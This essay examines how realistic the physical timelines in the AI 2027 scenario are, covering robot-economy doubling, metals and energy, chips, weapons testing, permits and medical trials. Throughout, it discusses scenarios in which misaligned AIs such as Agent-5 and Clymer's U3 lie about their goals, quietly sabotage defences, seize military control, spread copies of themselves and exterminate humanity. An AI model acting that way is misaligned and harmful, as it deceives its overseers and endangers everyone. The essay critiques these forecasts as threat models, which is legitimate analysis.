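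The pace depends heavily on working hours and construction time. If everything runs around the clock and new plants start work as soon as they are paid for, electricity doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, it takes 4.3 years. With a one-year lag and 30 percent reinvested, it takes close to seven years. The two and a half years in AI 2027 would be just long enough for one doubling in the fastest of these cases.

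Existing buildings and equipment would speed up growth less than AI 2027's footnote about trade suggests. Binder let his planner demolish them and reuse the materials, and electricity doubled at most a few months sooner, even when almost none of the material was wasted. Much of the existing stock is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people are using most of the rest. But in the slower early stages, trade with the ordinary economy supplies nearly everything. Robot makers already benefit from this trade. Denain and Rivière found that production of four-legged robots, about 81,000 in 2025, was doubling every 10 months under human managers. An industry that small can buy whatever it needs from much larger ones, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast the larger ones could double.

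This also explains how AI 2027's million robots a month could be realistic while its overall growth is not. At $30,000 each, 12 million robots a year would cost $360 billion, a little over 1 percent of American output. Building them would strain the makers of gears and motors but not the steel industry. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. If production in AI 2027 stayed at a million a month from the end of 2028, the total would reach 20 million around the middle of 2030, roughly a year and a half sooner. That difference is much smaller than the one for the economy as a whole.

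### Work that only people can do

Binder's calculation assumes that robots can do every job that industry needs. If some jobs still needed people, a shortage of workers might again limit growth. Binder replies that people freed from the automated jobs could do the remaining ones. If only one task in 20 still needs a person, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers.

This works well if most people can learn the remaining tasks, or if an AI can talk them through the work. It works less well if the tasks require ten years of experience in a chip plant, or someone at a remote mine. Lee raised both problems in his debate with Cotra, and unemployed workers such as accountants could not quickly solve either. Still, production would have to double more than four times to reach twenty times today's level, and Binder expects the AIs to have automated the last tasks by then, which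 seems likely. Until that happened, the AIs would still need people, so this objection, like Lee's doubts about robots, matters more for the extermination in 2030 than for the growth before it.

### Metals, oil and electricity

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect raw materials to run out. It thinks the robot economy would begin by buying from human mines, and by the time it outgrew them, the AIs would have found new deposits and better ways to process ore. The project suggests that robots could strip-mine the seabed. Forethought argues more generally that people have often predicted that a shortage of some essential resource would stop growth, and that substitutes or better mining have repeatedly proved them wrong.

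Binder's estimates for individual metals mostly support this. Iron, the most important, is plentiful in good ores, but copper is scarcer. The average copper ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. An economy five times as large would need to mine ores with about 0.25 percent, which take roughly twice as much mining equipment per ton of copper. An economy ten times as large would need ores approaching 0.1 percent, the point where the remaining copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock and takes at least a hundred times as much energy to extract. But aluminium could replace most of the copper. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

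Mining is such a small part of the economy that even large increases in its cost have little effect on growth. Poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. These figures reflect only how hard it is to extract more ore from existing mines. Opening a new mine often takes ten years or more, but the calculation assumes the same few months as for any other construction project. Superintelligent AI might find the ore in weeks, but somebody would still have to dig down to it and build the roads and processing plants. Existing mines could supply the first few million robots, so delays in opening new ones would matter more in 2030 than in 2028.

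Oil is the exception. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels left to extract. Growing fivefold with today's methods would need more oil than exists. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would severely damage the climate, which might not deter an AI that planned to kill everyone.

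An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need solar panels, batteries or nuclear plants, all of which take more capital per unit of reliable power. At today's costs, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one. This may be too optimistic, because one of his solar cases includes only four hours of battery storage, which he accepts is not enough. Factories could need less storage if they did more of their work during the day, but leaving machines idle at night would also slow growth somewhat.

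A fast-growing economy might also want cheap, disposable infrastructure, as Binder discussed in a podcast interview with Forethought. If the economy grows at 0.6 a year, output five years from now is worth only about 5 percent as much as output today, because anything built today could have multiplied twentyfold by then. A solar farm that fell apart after six years would be almost as useful as one that lasted thirty, and might be much cheaper and quicker to build. Estimates based on the cost of today's long-lived power stations may therefore somewhat understate how fast industry could double.

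### Diffusion and economists' bottlenecks

New technologies usually take decades to spread through an economy. Binder thinks AI workers would spread faster, because employers can use them much like newly arrived skilled workers, and because companies have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. He argues that slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion by a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

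That is a good answer to someone who thinks explosive growth is impossible. It doesn't help AI 2027 much, because a delay of a few years would be longer than the whole build-up in the story. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, lists factory construction times and regulation among the bottlenecks that lead sceptics to expect a gradual takeoff over decades. AI 2027 mainly addresses doubts about research, and offers much less to someone who accepts that superintelligence will arrive but doubts that factories could be built so quickly.

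Economists often expect far less growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities. But another argument for slower growth, that services only people can provide will become a bottleneck, holds even for much better AI. People want haircuts, childcare and live music as well as manufactured goods, and more televisions don't make up for a lack of childcare. As goods get cheaper, these services take up a growing share of spending.

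The arithmetic can be the same as in Amdahl's formula. If half of spending goes on things AI can multiply and half on things it can't, and the two are poor substitutes for each other, then *p* is 0.5 in a common version of the model. The value of total output can then never more than double, even if the economy makes a million times as many of the things AI can multiply.

Binder avoids the problem by counting physical output instead of GDP. This is clearly the right measure for a takeover, which would require goods such as power stations and drones but not services such as haircuts. Only a shortage of something the factories themselves need could then be a bottleneck. Input-output tables already treat those needs as strict, with no input able to replace another, so a machine maker short of steel can't use extra plastic instead. Binder's one-year doubling includes these dependencies but assumes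 that every input can expand as fast as the rest.

### Chips

Advanced chips are the most likely exception. Chip plants take years to build and depend on a few suppliers of very complicated machines, who depend on other suppliers in turn. Binder replies that chips would be a small part of the physical capital in an automated economy, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more plants than it needs at first. He adds that he hasn't looked at this in detail, and that the problem could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables.

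Overbuilding works only if someone starts early enough. The current shortage of memory chips may last until 2030, even though AI companies will pay very high prices for more. If so, the industry will have taken about four years to catch up with demand, whereas Binder's calculation allows about six months for a new building and one month for its equipment. Part of the delay is deliberate, because memory makers have been through many gluts and have good reason not to build plants that might stand empty in five years. A central planner with no shareholders would build more and sooner. But it would still have to order from the same few toolmakers, and a decision made in early 2028 would add little to that year's chip supply.

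Whether this would hold back the robots depends on how much computing each one needs. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, a million billion operations a second. At that rate, a server with eight current AI chips could run about 30 robots, and a year's output of 12 million robots would need 3.2 million chips. That is only a little more than the 2.5 million OpenBrain has in late 2025 in the story. But the plausible range around Carlsmith's estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed 100 times the central figure, the same robots would need 320 million chips, and the supply of chips would limit the number of working robots however quickly a car plant could start making their bodies.

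## Developing and building new weapons

AI 2027 gives a multiplier for the speed of AI research and a guess for how quickly factories can be converted, but it gives only dates for weapons. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using its AI to build new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and could use AI to help with a nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist all of these threats, and the commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By 2029, both countries are "bristling with new weapons".

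The phrase "within a few months" in Agent-5's promise could mean that the weapons would be ready by then, or that they could resist whatever China managed to build by then. The promise is a weak forecast either way, because Agent-5 is lying about its goals and wants control of the armed forces. The dates are better evidence of what the AI Futures Project assumes. If work begins in mid-2028 and both arsenals are full by mid-2029, the weapons take about a year, or about 18 months counting from December 2027, when superintelligence arrives.

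### Twelve years or two months

How fast the assumed pace is depends on which real programmes it is compared with. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its 2025 assessment that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average from start to first usable version. A faster route, for systems that need less invention, is meant to deliver within five years.

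Drone makers in Ukraine work much faster, often changing a drone's radio or software within weeks. Each side tends to counter the other's latest change within a few months. New types of drone take longer. Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, took roughly a year to go from their first appearances in 2024 to wide use by both armies.

| Precedent | Time taken | Speedup needed to finish in 4 months | Speedup needed to finish in a year |
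|---|---|---|---|
| Major US weapons programme | About 12 years | 36 | 12 |
| Faster US route | 5 years | 15 | 5 |
| US warplane, Second World War, from design to 500th aircraft | 3 to 4 years | 9 to 12 | 3 to 4 |
| New type of drone in Ukraine | About a year | 3 | None |
| Modified drone in Ukraine | 1 to 3 months | None | None |

If weapons programmes sped up fivefold, the speedup guessed for factories, a 12-year programme that began in January 2028 would deliver its first weapons around the end of May 2030, just before the extermination. A five-year programme would take one year.

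Neither end of the table is a fair precedent for everything in the scenario. The GAO's 12-year average includes ships and aircraft that have to keep crews alive for decades, and much of the time goes to changing requirements, budget disputes and contracts. A superintelligence with a willing government could probably avoid most of that. But the average covers only the time to a first usable version, not a full arsenal.

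Ukrainian drones are cheap and disposable, and their makers can use parts from existing suppliers and test the drones in combat. An engineer who changes a radio can find out within days whether Russian jammers still defeat it. The United States and China can't learn this way in AI 2027 because they aren't fighting each other. Each has to guess what the other will do and test its weapons against its own imitation of the other's forces.

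### Where the time would go

The table below shows a made-up 12-year programme whose stages run one after another. Design is sped up 200 times, based on the AIs' thinking speed in mid-2028, and prototypes and production are sped up 5 times, as in the guess for factories. The figures for testing and training are only illustrative.

| Stage | Ordinary time | Speedup | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, contracts and design | 4 years | 200 | 1 week |
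| Building prototypes | 2 years | 5 | 5 months |
| Testing and redesign | 3 years | 3 | 12 months |
| Setting up production | 2 years | 5 | 5 months |
| Training | 1 year | 4 | 3 months |
| Whole programme | 12 years | 5.8 | 25 months |

Testing twice as fast would save six months, while designing twice as fast would save about four days, so the scenario depends much more on short tests than on fast design. A better designer could still help a great deal by leaving fewer mistakes to find in testing.

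The AIs could also overlap the stages by having factories and soldiers prepare while the tests were still running. The programme would then take about 17 months and finish around the middle of 2029, close to the date in the story. The risk is that a fault found late would already be in every weapon built, as happened with American bombers in the Second World War.

Training is easier to shorten if the weapons have no crews. In the story, Agent-5 also takes over much of the planning, and in every wargame it proves to be the best strategist the United States has. But armed forces also need doctrine, an agreed way of using their weapons together. *Modern War Journal* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability." Wargames can test doctrine, but only as well as they imitate the enemy.

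### Small drones, interceptors and submarines

The weapons in the scenario would take very different amounts of time to develop and build. Besides the weapons in the main text, Kokotajlo and Lifland list undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines, small attack drones that spies could smuggle in, and versions of Agent-5 for intelligence, espionage and command.

| Weapon or use | What it could build on | Likely slowest step |
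|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, hacking and command | Existing data centres and networks | Getting access and trust |
| Small attack drones that need no signal | Existing drone parts and factories | Making them reliable, then moving them into place |
| Insect-sized drones that poison soldiers | Very little | Inventing and mass-producing tiny parts |
| Bird-sized drones that hunt the insects | Some small-drone production | Testing against insects that someone has to build first |
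| Drones that follow submarines | Existing undersea drones, in small numbers | Long trials at sea |
| New long-range missiles and interceptors | Missile plants with low output | Flight tests and rocket production |

Small attack drones fit the scenario's dates best. They would work like the first-person-view drones in Ukraine, which a pilot steers by video, but they wouldn't need a signal from a pilot. Most of the new work is therefore software, which a team can test on hundreds of cheap drones, replacing any that crash. Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024, so mass-producing them doesn't require superintelligence.

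In June 2025, two months after the AI Futures Project published the scenario, Ukraine carried out a similar attack. It smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bombers on several airbases. President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. The drones were fairly ordinary, so most of that time probably went on planning and on moving people and equipment unnoticed. Faster thinking would shorten the planning much more than it would shorten the movement of people and equipment.

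Interceptors for long-range missiles, by contrast, are rarely tested. The United States carried out about 20 intercept tests of its main system between 1999 and 2023, and only a little over half succeeded. Each test uses up an interceptor and a target missile, and engineers then have to work out what happened. Much of the gap between tests was due to limited funding and caution, so a government that feared defeat could test far more often.

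A new interceptor would still need many tests. If an interceptor fails 10 percent of the time, its chance of passing 29 tests in a row is just under 5 percent. A country that wanted 95 percent confidence that its interceptor works at least 90 percent of the time would therefore need 29 straight successes, which would take almost seven months at one test a week. Any failure that led to a new design would restart the count.

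A 90 percent interception rate also isn't very good against nuclear weapons, since ten of every hundred warheads would get through. Firing three interceptors at each warhead would let only one in a thousand through if the interceptors failed independently. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to fool the next two. A superintelligence could simulate an interceptor's flight very well, but it could only guess at decoys the enemy had kept secret.

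Testing the submarine drones would also be slow. An American missile submarine typically stays on patrol for around 11 weeks, so a test of whether drones can follow one for a whole patrol takes that long. The navy could run several trials at once against its own submarines, but trials against Chinese ones would reveal what it was doing. The drones must also follow almost every submarine at once. If they had an independent 95 percent chance of staying with each submarine, they would have a 74 percent chance of staying with all of a fleet of six, and only a 49 percent chance with a fleet of 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a few thousand drones might be needed, which would require more manufacturing but would let one group hand over to another.

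A year therefore seems reasonable for small drones and AI-run intelligence, optimistic for submarine tracking, and very optimistic for an interceptor that a government could rely on. Insect-sized drones are harder to judge, because how soon they could be built depends on inventions that nobody has made.

The takeover could still succeed if most of these weapons were delayed. The American and Chinese AIs never intend to fight each other, and they use the arms race mainly as a reason to ask for factories and control of the armed forces. Having only a convincing prototype of an interceptor could be enough for that. The takeover itself relies on biological weapons, which kill most people in 2030, and drones, which hunt the survivors. The AIs have had two and a half years to prepare both.

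### Aschenbrenner's few years and Clymer's two

Other takeover scenarios are no more precise about weapons. Ten months before AI 2027 appeared, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He expected drone swarms and robot armies, then new kinds of weapon, including laser defences that could stop any missile. He compared older arsenals facing such weapons to a 19th-century brigade with horses and bayonets facing a modern army.

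His clearest number is for AI research. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, automated researchers compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a speedup of at least 10 times. For the wider world, he asks readers to imagine the crises and dangers of the 20th century happening in "mere years". If that meant five years, events would move 20 times faster. But the comparison covers political turmoil as well as technology, and he doesn't give separate speeds for design, testing and production.

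Aschenbrenner is more cautious than AI 2027 about robots. He thinks they could plausibly add "a few years of delay", because developers would have to solve the remaining software problems, test robots in the physical world and build the first ones without robot labour. A three-year delay from December 2027 would put robot armies at the end of 2030, after the extermination in AI 2027. He adds that robots may not be necessary, since a superintelligence might disable an enemy's forces by hacking them.

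He also compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb, which most scientists considered far-fetched when it was only about five years away. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb more than six years later, in 1945. That is good evidence that a frightened government can develop a completely new weapon much faster than the GAO's average, but doing it in one year would still require going more than six times as fast.

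*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) avoids most of these delays. Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines an AI called U3 that becomes superintelligent, secretly takes control of its developer's computers and spreads copies of itself around the world. U3 then uses fabricated intelligence reports to start a conventional war between major powers, and releases biological weapons that cause societies to collapse. It outgrows what is left of the world's governments from hidden industrial bases, with the help of human collaborators, and finally confines the few survivors.

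Clymer's scenario takes two years in total, which leaves very little time to develop new weapons. It needs few of them, because human armies can fight the war with what they already have. U3, the AI in the scenario, also doesn't have to match the American or Chinese economy, only grow faster than what remains of both.

The drawback is that U3 destroys the ordinary economy, which in Binder's model supplies nearly all of a young robot industry's early growth. After the collapse, U3 would have only its stockpiles, whatever it could salvage, and the people in its bases. The AIs in AI 2027 instead keep the human economy running until they no longer need it, but they must build far more before they act.

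A writer in Small Wars Journal is not persuaded by objections about bottlenecks in general. The writer says that people raised the same objection when *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 appeared, and that the timeline predictions in both have been remarkably accurate so far. But those predictions were about AI systems. The AI Futures Project itself finds that real progress has been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and none of the dates for weapons has arrived yet.

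### Would defence speed up too?

These estimates all concern how quickly the attacker could arm itself. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He expects AI to progress more slowly, but he accepted the scenario's speed for the sake of argument and pointed out that AI 2027 also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings by then.

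He thinks cleaner air, quick detection of infections and stronger immunity could together reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20, and that detection would make a silent worldwide attack hard to carry out. He makes a similar argument about hacking. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have a large advantage, but software developers who had one too could fix the bugs before releasing the program. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

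Buterin's defences have an advantage over most of the weapons because filters and lamps already exist and need little testing. But defenders have to install them in a very large number of buildings, because an attacker can choose where to strike. Buterin accepts that his defences wouldn't stop some weapons, such as mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks such weapons couldn't produce a sudden, clean victory.

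Kokotajlo (2025), in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly superintelligence could prepare and deploy countermeasures in time, but said the scenario doesn't contain one. By 2028 the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their competitors, so the misaligned AIs planning the attack would also design the defences. They could fund many impressive safety projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop the attack. The alignment researcher Abram Demski made much the same point.

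Tom Davidson of Forethought doubted that this would be easy to hide. OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts to list promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what a missing idea meant, and the few who suspected the worst wouldn't persuade the rest. His reply seems right for the story as written, where the company's leaders already trust the AI. He accepted that the situation would be different if the leaders distrusted it and were determined to build defences.

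Even with a friendly rival, Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome. Davidson thought six months would be fine, since large physical projects take years anyway. They may be measuring the lead in different ways. At 200 times human speed, six months is a century of thinking. In an industry that doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader only about 1.4 times larger, or about 1.7 times with the 7.6-month doubling implied by AI 2027. A century of extra thought could win a contest of hacking or strategy, but it would help much less in a race to build interceptors or fit air filters.

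A rival also has to side with humans. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought a government might well use several companies' AIs in its armed forces, but that those AIs could all be misaligned and divide the gains among themselves. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with humans and expose the others. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted people would credibly offer enough.

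Kokotajlo also said that a country could survive the first attack and still lose the war that followed. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers but then lose to an army of robots built by the combined industries of the United States and China. He conceded that a real takeover would probably look more like a messy war than the clean strike in AI 2027. His team had kept the strike simple partly to save words. In a messy war, the AIs would need large numbers of weapons that worked against an enemy that fought back, and the months spent testing and building them would matter much more than they do in the published ending.

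## Permits, trials and political consent

AI 2027 does not assign a multiplier to permits. In its story, the build-up of 2028 depends on which rules governments drop. The United States and China waive red tape for factories and laboratories in special economic zones to speed up their arms race. Officials outside the zones are often less helpful.

| Date in the story | What needs permission | What happens |
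|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Military use of OpenBrain's AI | Bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow it down |
| 2028 | Factories and laboratories in the zones | Governments waive the rules |
| 2028 | New medicines | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them at record speed, which is still "excruciatingly slow" |
| Late 2029 | More zones around the world | Governments agree easily, because early investors are now trillionaires |
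| Early 2030 | Factories where people live | The AI gets permission with little trouble |

In AI 2027, the US military is slow to adopt AI in 2026 despite a contract meant to avoid delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify a type of agreement that bypasses many of the Pentagon's usual purchasing rules, and they give it a high priority rating. They aren't confident about these details, but the slow adoption is believable because the military would still have to connect the AI to decades-old databases and teach officers how to use it.

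By 2028, both governments are much more frightened because each believes the other is building weapons that could defeat it. That fear is a plausible reason to waive rules for factories but not for medicines, since a year's delay to a cancer drug wouldn't cause either country to lose a war, and voters blame regulators for drugs that harm people. The choice also suits the plot, because the takeover needs robot factories but not new medicines.

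### Why governments would agree

Scott Alexander gives the main argument for the zones in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He supposes that full automation would make an economy grow 50 percent a year, and half-hearted automation 25 percent. He thinks that if China is also close to superintelligence, an American delay of more than a year or so would be a slow form of national suicide.

His numbers support a weaker conclusion. After one year, the faster economy would be 1.2 times as large as the slower one, and after five years about 2.5 times. A government would have good reason to remove rules that held up its factories for years. But a three-month environmental review would leave it only about 5 percent behind, which it might accept to avoid poisoning a river. The schedule in AI 2027 leaves less room for such reviews than a real government would have, because three months is a tenth of the time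 between the start of 2028 and the extermination.

Alexander sees the zones as a natural solution when superintelligences are ready to build but the rest of the economy hasn't changed. Governments could give them some land, perhaps a desert, and let them fill it with factories. He accepts that this wouldn't work for everything, because the first robots might have to come from existing car plants in ordinary cities. Even there, a government could create small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. The car plants already have roads, power and permission to operate, so permits should matter less for converting them than for building the new factories that follow.

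AI 2027 assumes that the politics change within months. In October 2027, Congress is sending subpoenas to OpenBrain, and many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority. A few months later, the government is waiving rules so OpenBrain's AI can build factories. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president to interfere, and they expect the White House to help by cutting red tape and overriding state laws.

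A president can speed up federal reviews, but states and cities issue many of the permits that a factory needs, and overriding their laws usually takes an act of Congress. In AI 2027, Agent-5's lobbying makes approval easier. The AI Futures Project says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That level of skill seems too low to win approval for the special economic zones, because companies already employ plenty of lobbyists and rarely get exemptions this broad within months. Most of the political support would probably have to come from fear of China, trillions of dollars of investment and generous payments to people who lose their jobs.

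### What earlier waivers achieved

Germany's response to the war in Ukraine is a good precedent for the scenario. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas by sea. In May, its parliament passed a law that let such projects skip environmental impact assessments under certain conditions. Building a terminal would normally have taken years, but the first one, at Wilhelmshaven, opened in December, less than ten months after the invasion.

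Besides the waiver, the project was fast because the terminal was a ship that already existed, and the builders mainly had to provide a jetty and a pipeline. A new robot factory would need far more equipment that still had to be made.

The American border wall is a less encouraging precedent. Since 2005, the secretary of homeland security has had the power to waive any law that would delay barriers on the border. The first Trump administration completed around 450 miles of barrier in four years, but most of it replaced older barriers, and only about 50 miles of the main wall went up where there had been none. Congress fought over the money, and much of the land along the Texas border belonged to private owners, so the government had to buy or seize it piece by piece.

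Zones on public land would avoid the problem with owners. The federal government owns about 80 percent of Nevada, for example. But a desert site has few workers nearby, little water and often no large power line, and waiving rules doesn't fix those shortages.

### Data centres and the power grid

Governments have already begun cutting rules for physical AI projects, though so far mostly for data centres. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended eliminating or greatly shortening environmental reviews for data centres, according to Morgan Lewis' *‘America’s AI Action Plan’ Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). One proposal was a categorical exclusion, which lets agencies approve a whole class of projects without fully reviewing each one.

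Anthropic, which wants more data centres, argued in a report on AI infrastructure that the executive branch could enable rapid construction without new powers from Congress. If so, Kokotajlo and Lifland are right to rely on the White House, at least for part of the work. But Anthropic also listed shortages of supplies, finance and labour, which no agency can waive. Plautz and Marshall (2025), in *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, reported that it was unclear how officials would carry out parts of Trump's plan, or whether the plan would provide enough power. Critics warned that it could slow the growth of new power supply.

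Connecting to the grid can take longer than getting approval to build. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical American power plant that started up in 2023 had asked for its connection nearly five years earlier. Grid operators have to check that a new plant or a large new customer won't overload the lines, and someone may then have to build more. In August 2026, even Texas, which is known for light regulation, paused grid connections. Local decisions can therefore delay projects even when national policy is to build quickly.

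A builder can sometimes save time by generating power on site instead of connecting to the grid. Musk's data centre in Memphis, which Huang praised for its speed, ran on gas turbines before the county issued an air permit for them. The company relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which environmental groups disputed. In a special economic zone, nobody could raise that objection, but the factories would still need the turbines. Manufacturers of large turbines have a backlog of several years, and a government could supply its own projects sooner only by delaying someone else's.

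China may have less trouble with power. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) noted that China had added a great deal of clean generation in 2023, and that its regional grids need less new investment because they are younger than most. In AI 2027, China puts its main AI project beside the world's largest nuclear power station in 2026, and the site has enough power at least a year before it has enough chips.

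This difference could push the United States to waive more rules, as the scenario assumes. But American politicians have worried for years about how quickly China builds while the connection queues have grown longer, which is evidence that rivalry changes policy slowly. The threat in AI 2027 is far more frightening than losing a share of the solar panel market, so governments would probably respond faster, but nobody knows whether they would do so within months.

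### How long a medical trial has to take

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known account of what would still slow down a very intelligent AI. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists five limits on it. Work in the physical world has to wait for cells to grow and machines to move. Some fields lack data that more thinking can't supply. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a powerful AI to predict well. People impose limits through laws, habits and ethical rules. Finally, no amount of intelligence can break physical laws.

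Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the ordinary speed. He expects AI to get around many of the limits on this speed over time, for example by inventing better laboratory methods. But he thinks some experimental delay is unavoidable and that researchers have to do a certain number of experiments one after another.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the essay commendable but disagree with its suggestion that people who expect even faster change are unrealistic. Their scenario has cures for most diseases by the end of 2029, about two years after superintelligence arrives. That is hard to reconcile with medicines still moving slowly through the FDA in 2028.

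The FDA authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine 342 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, at a time when the US government was in a hurry.

| Stage | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | Thinking |
| Preparing for the first volunteer | 63 | Making doses, safety checks and paperwork |
| Early trials | 133 | Watching for immune responses and side effects, and choosing a dose |
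| Main trial, until the application | 126 | Recruiting 30,000 people, giving two doses and waiting for infections |
| Review | 18 | The FDA's checks |

Instant design would have saved two days and abolishing the review would have saved 18, which together would have shortened the whole programme by only 6 percent. The government had already removed much of the usual waiting by paying companies to prepare for production before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

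Biology and rules both contributed to the rest. Volunteers waited 28 days between doses because the immune system needs time to respond. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, because side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The government could have dropped that rule, but doctors would then have discovered any serious side effects in the general public.

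The wait for infections was easier to shorten. Volunteers went about their ordinary lives until enough of them had caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked. Twice as many volunteers would have produced the same number of infections in about half the time. Researchers could also have infected people deliberately, as a British team did in 2021 with a small group of young adults. Ethical objections are one reason companies didn't test their vaccines this way, so part of the wait depended on what people would permit.

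Better drugs would also need smaller trials. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If doctors can recruit 100 patients a month, a trial of 1,600 takes 16 months to fill and a trial of 400 takes four. If they then watch each patient for a year, the total falls from 28 months to 16, so doubling the drug's effect makes the trial only 1.75 times faster.

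Amodei's tenfold speedup could happen without every trial becoming ten times shorter. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials today never reach the market, so an AI that picked better candidates could get many more cures from the same number of trials. It could also work on hundreds of diseases at once. Together, these gains make 5 to 10 years believable for much of medicine. The two years in AI 2027 would be enough for treatments that work quickly and obviously, but not for proving that a drug prevents dementia ten years later.

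These delays apply much more to the benefits of AI than to its dangers. An AI making a biological weapon would skip the FDA approval process that new drugs go through, and by 2030 the AIs in the story have enough control that they don't need anyone's consent.

### Whether AI will spread like other technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as AI 2027. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that each step has its own pace and that a laboratory breakthrough speeds up the later steps only a little.

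Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported good results, but when independent researchers tested the tool, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this give hospitals a reason to test new tools carefully, whatever the law requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

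The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025) that doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots in their work, often without waiting for their institutions to decide how. This is a fair point about chatbots, which anyone can open in a browser, but it applies less to a robot factory or a missile system, which an employee can't adopt alone.

Alexander gives a better answer on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AIs become superintelligent inside OpenBrain's data centres while the outside world has hardly changed. Hospitals and factories can adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect without delaying that step. When adoption begins, the AI redesigning them is far more capable than the engineers who rearranged factories around electric motors. The zones also let it start with empty buildings and new procedures, so much of the 40-year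 precedent may not apply.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do essentially any job as well as a person. They also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, but disagreed about how likely that was.

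The statement narrows the disagreement but doesn't support the zones. Someone can accept that strong AGI would change the world quickly and still expect lawsuits, planning disputes and cautious generals to delay it for a few years. Both sides also agreed that people shouldn't let AI make important decisions or control critical systems while nobody knows how to make it reliably safe. So the governments in AI 2027 give up precautions that its authors think they should keep.

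The weapons timeline is the hardest part of the scenario to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. Armed forces have strong reasons to distrust a new system that could fail in battle or attack the wrong target. In AI 2027, commanders accept taking humans out of the loop in about six months, mostly because they fear that China is doing the same. The United States and China are still at peace when this happens, and armies refuse some risks in peacetime that they would take in wartime.

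### Could one country hold back?

Binder thinks regulation will undoubtedly slow the use of robots, but he doubts it could stop it. If one American state bans automated factories, companies can build them in another state, which collects the profits. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China will soon have a much larger industry. Even if both banned them, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them. Any country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years, so Binder expects at least one country to do so.

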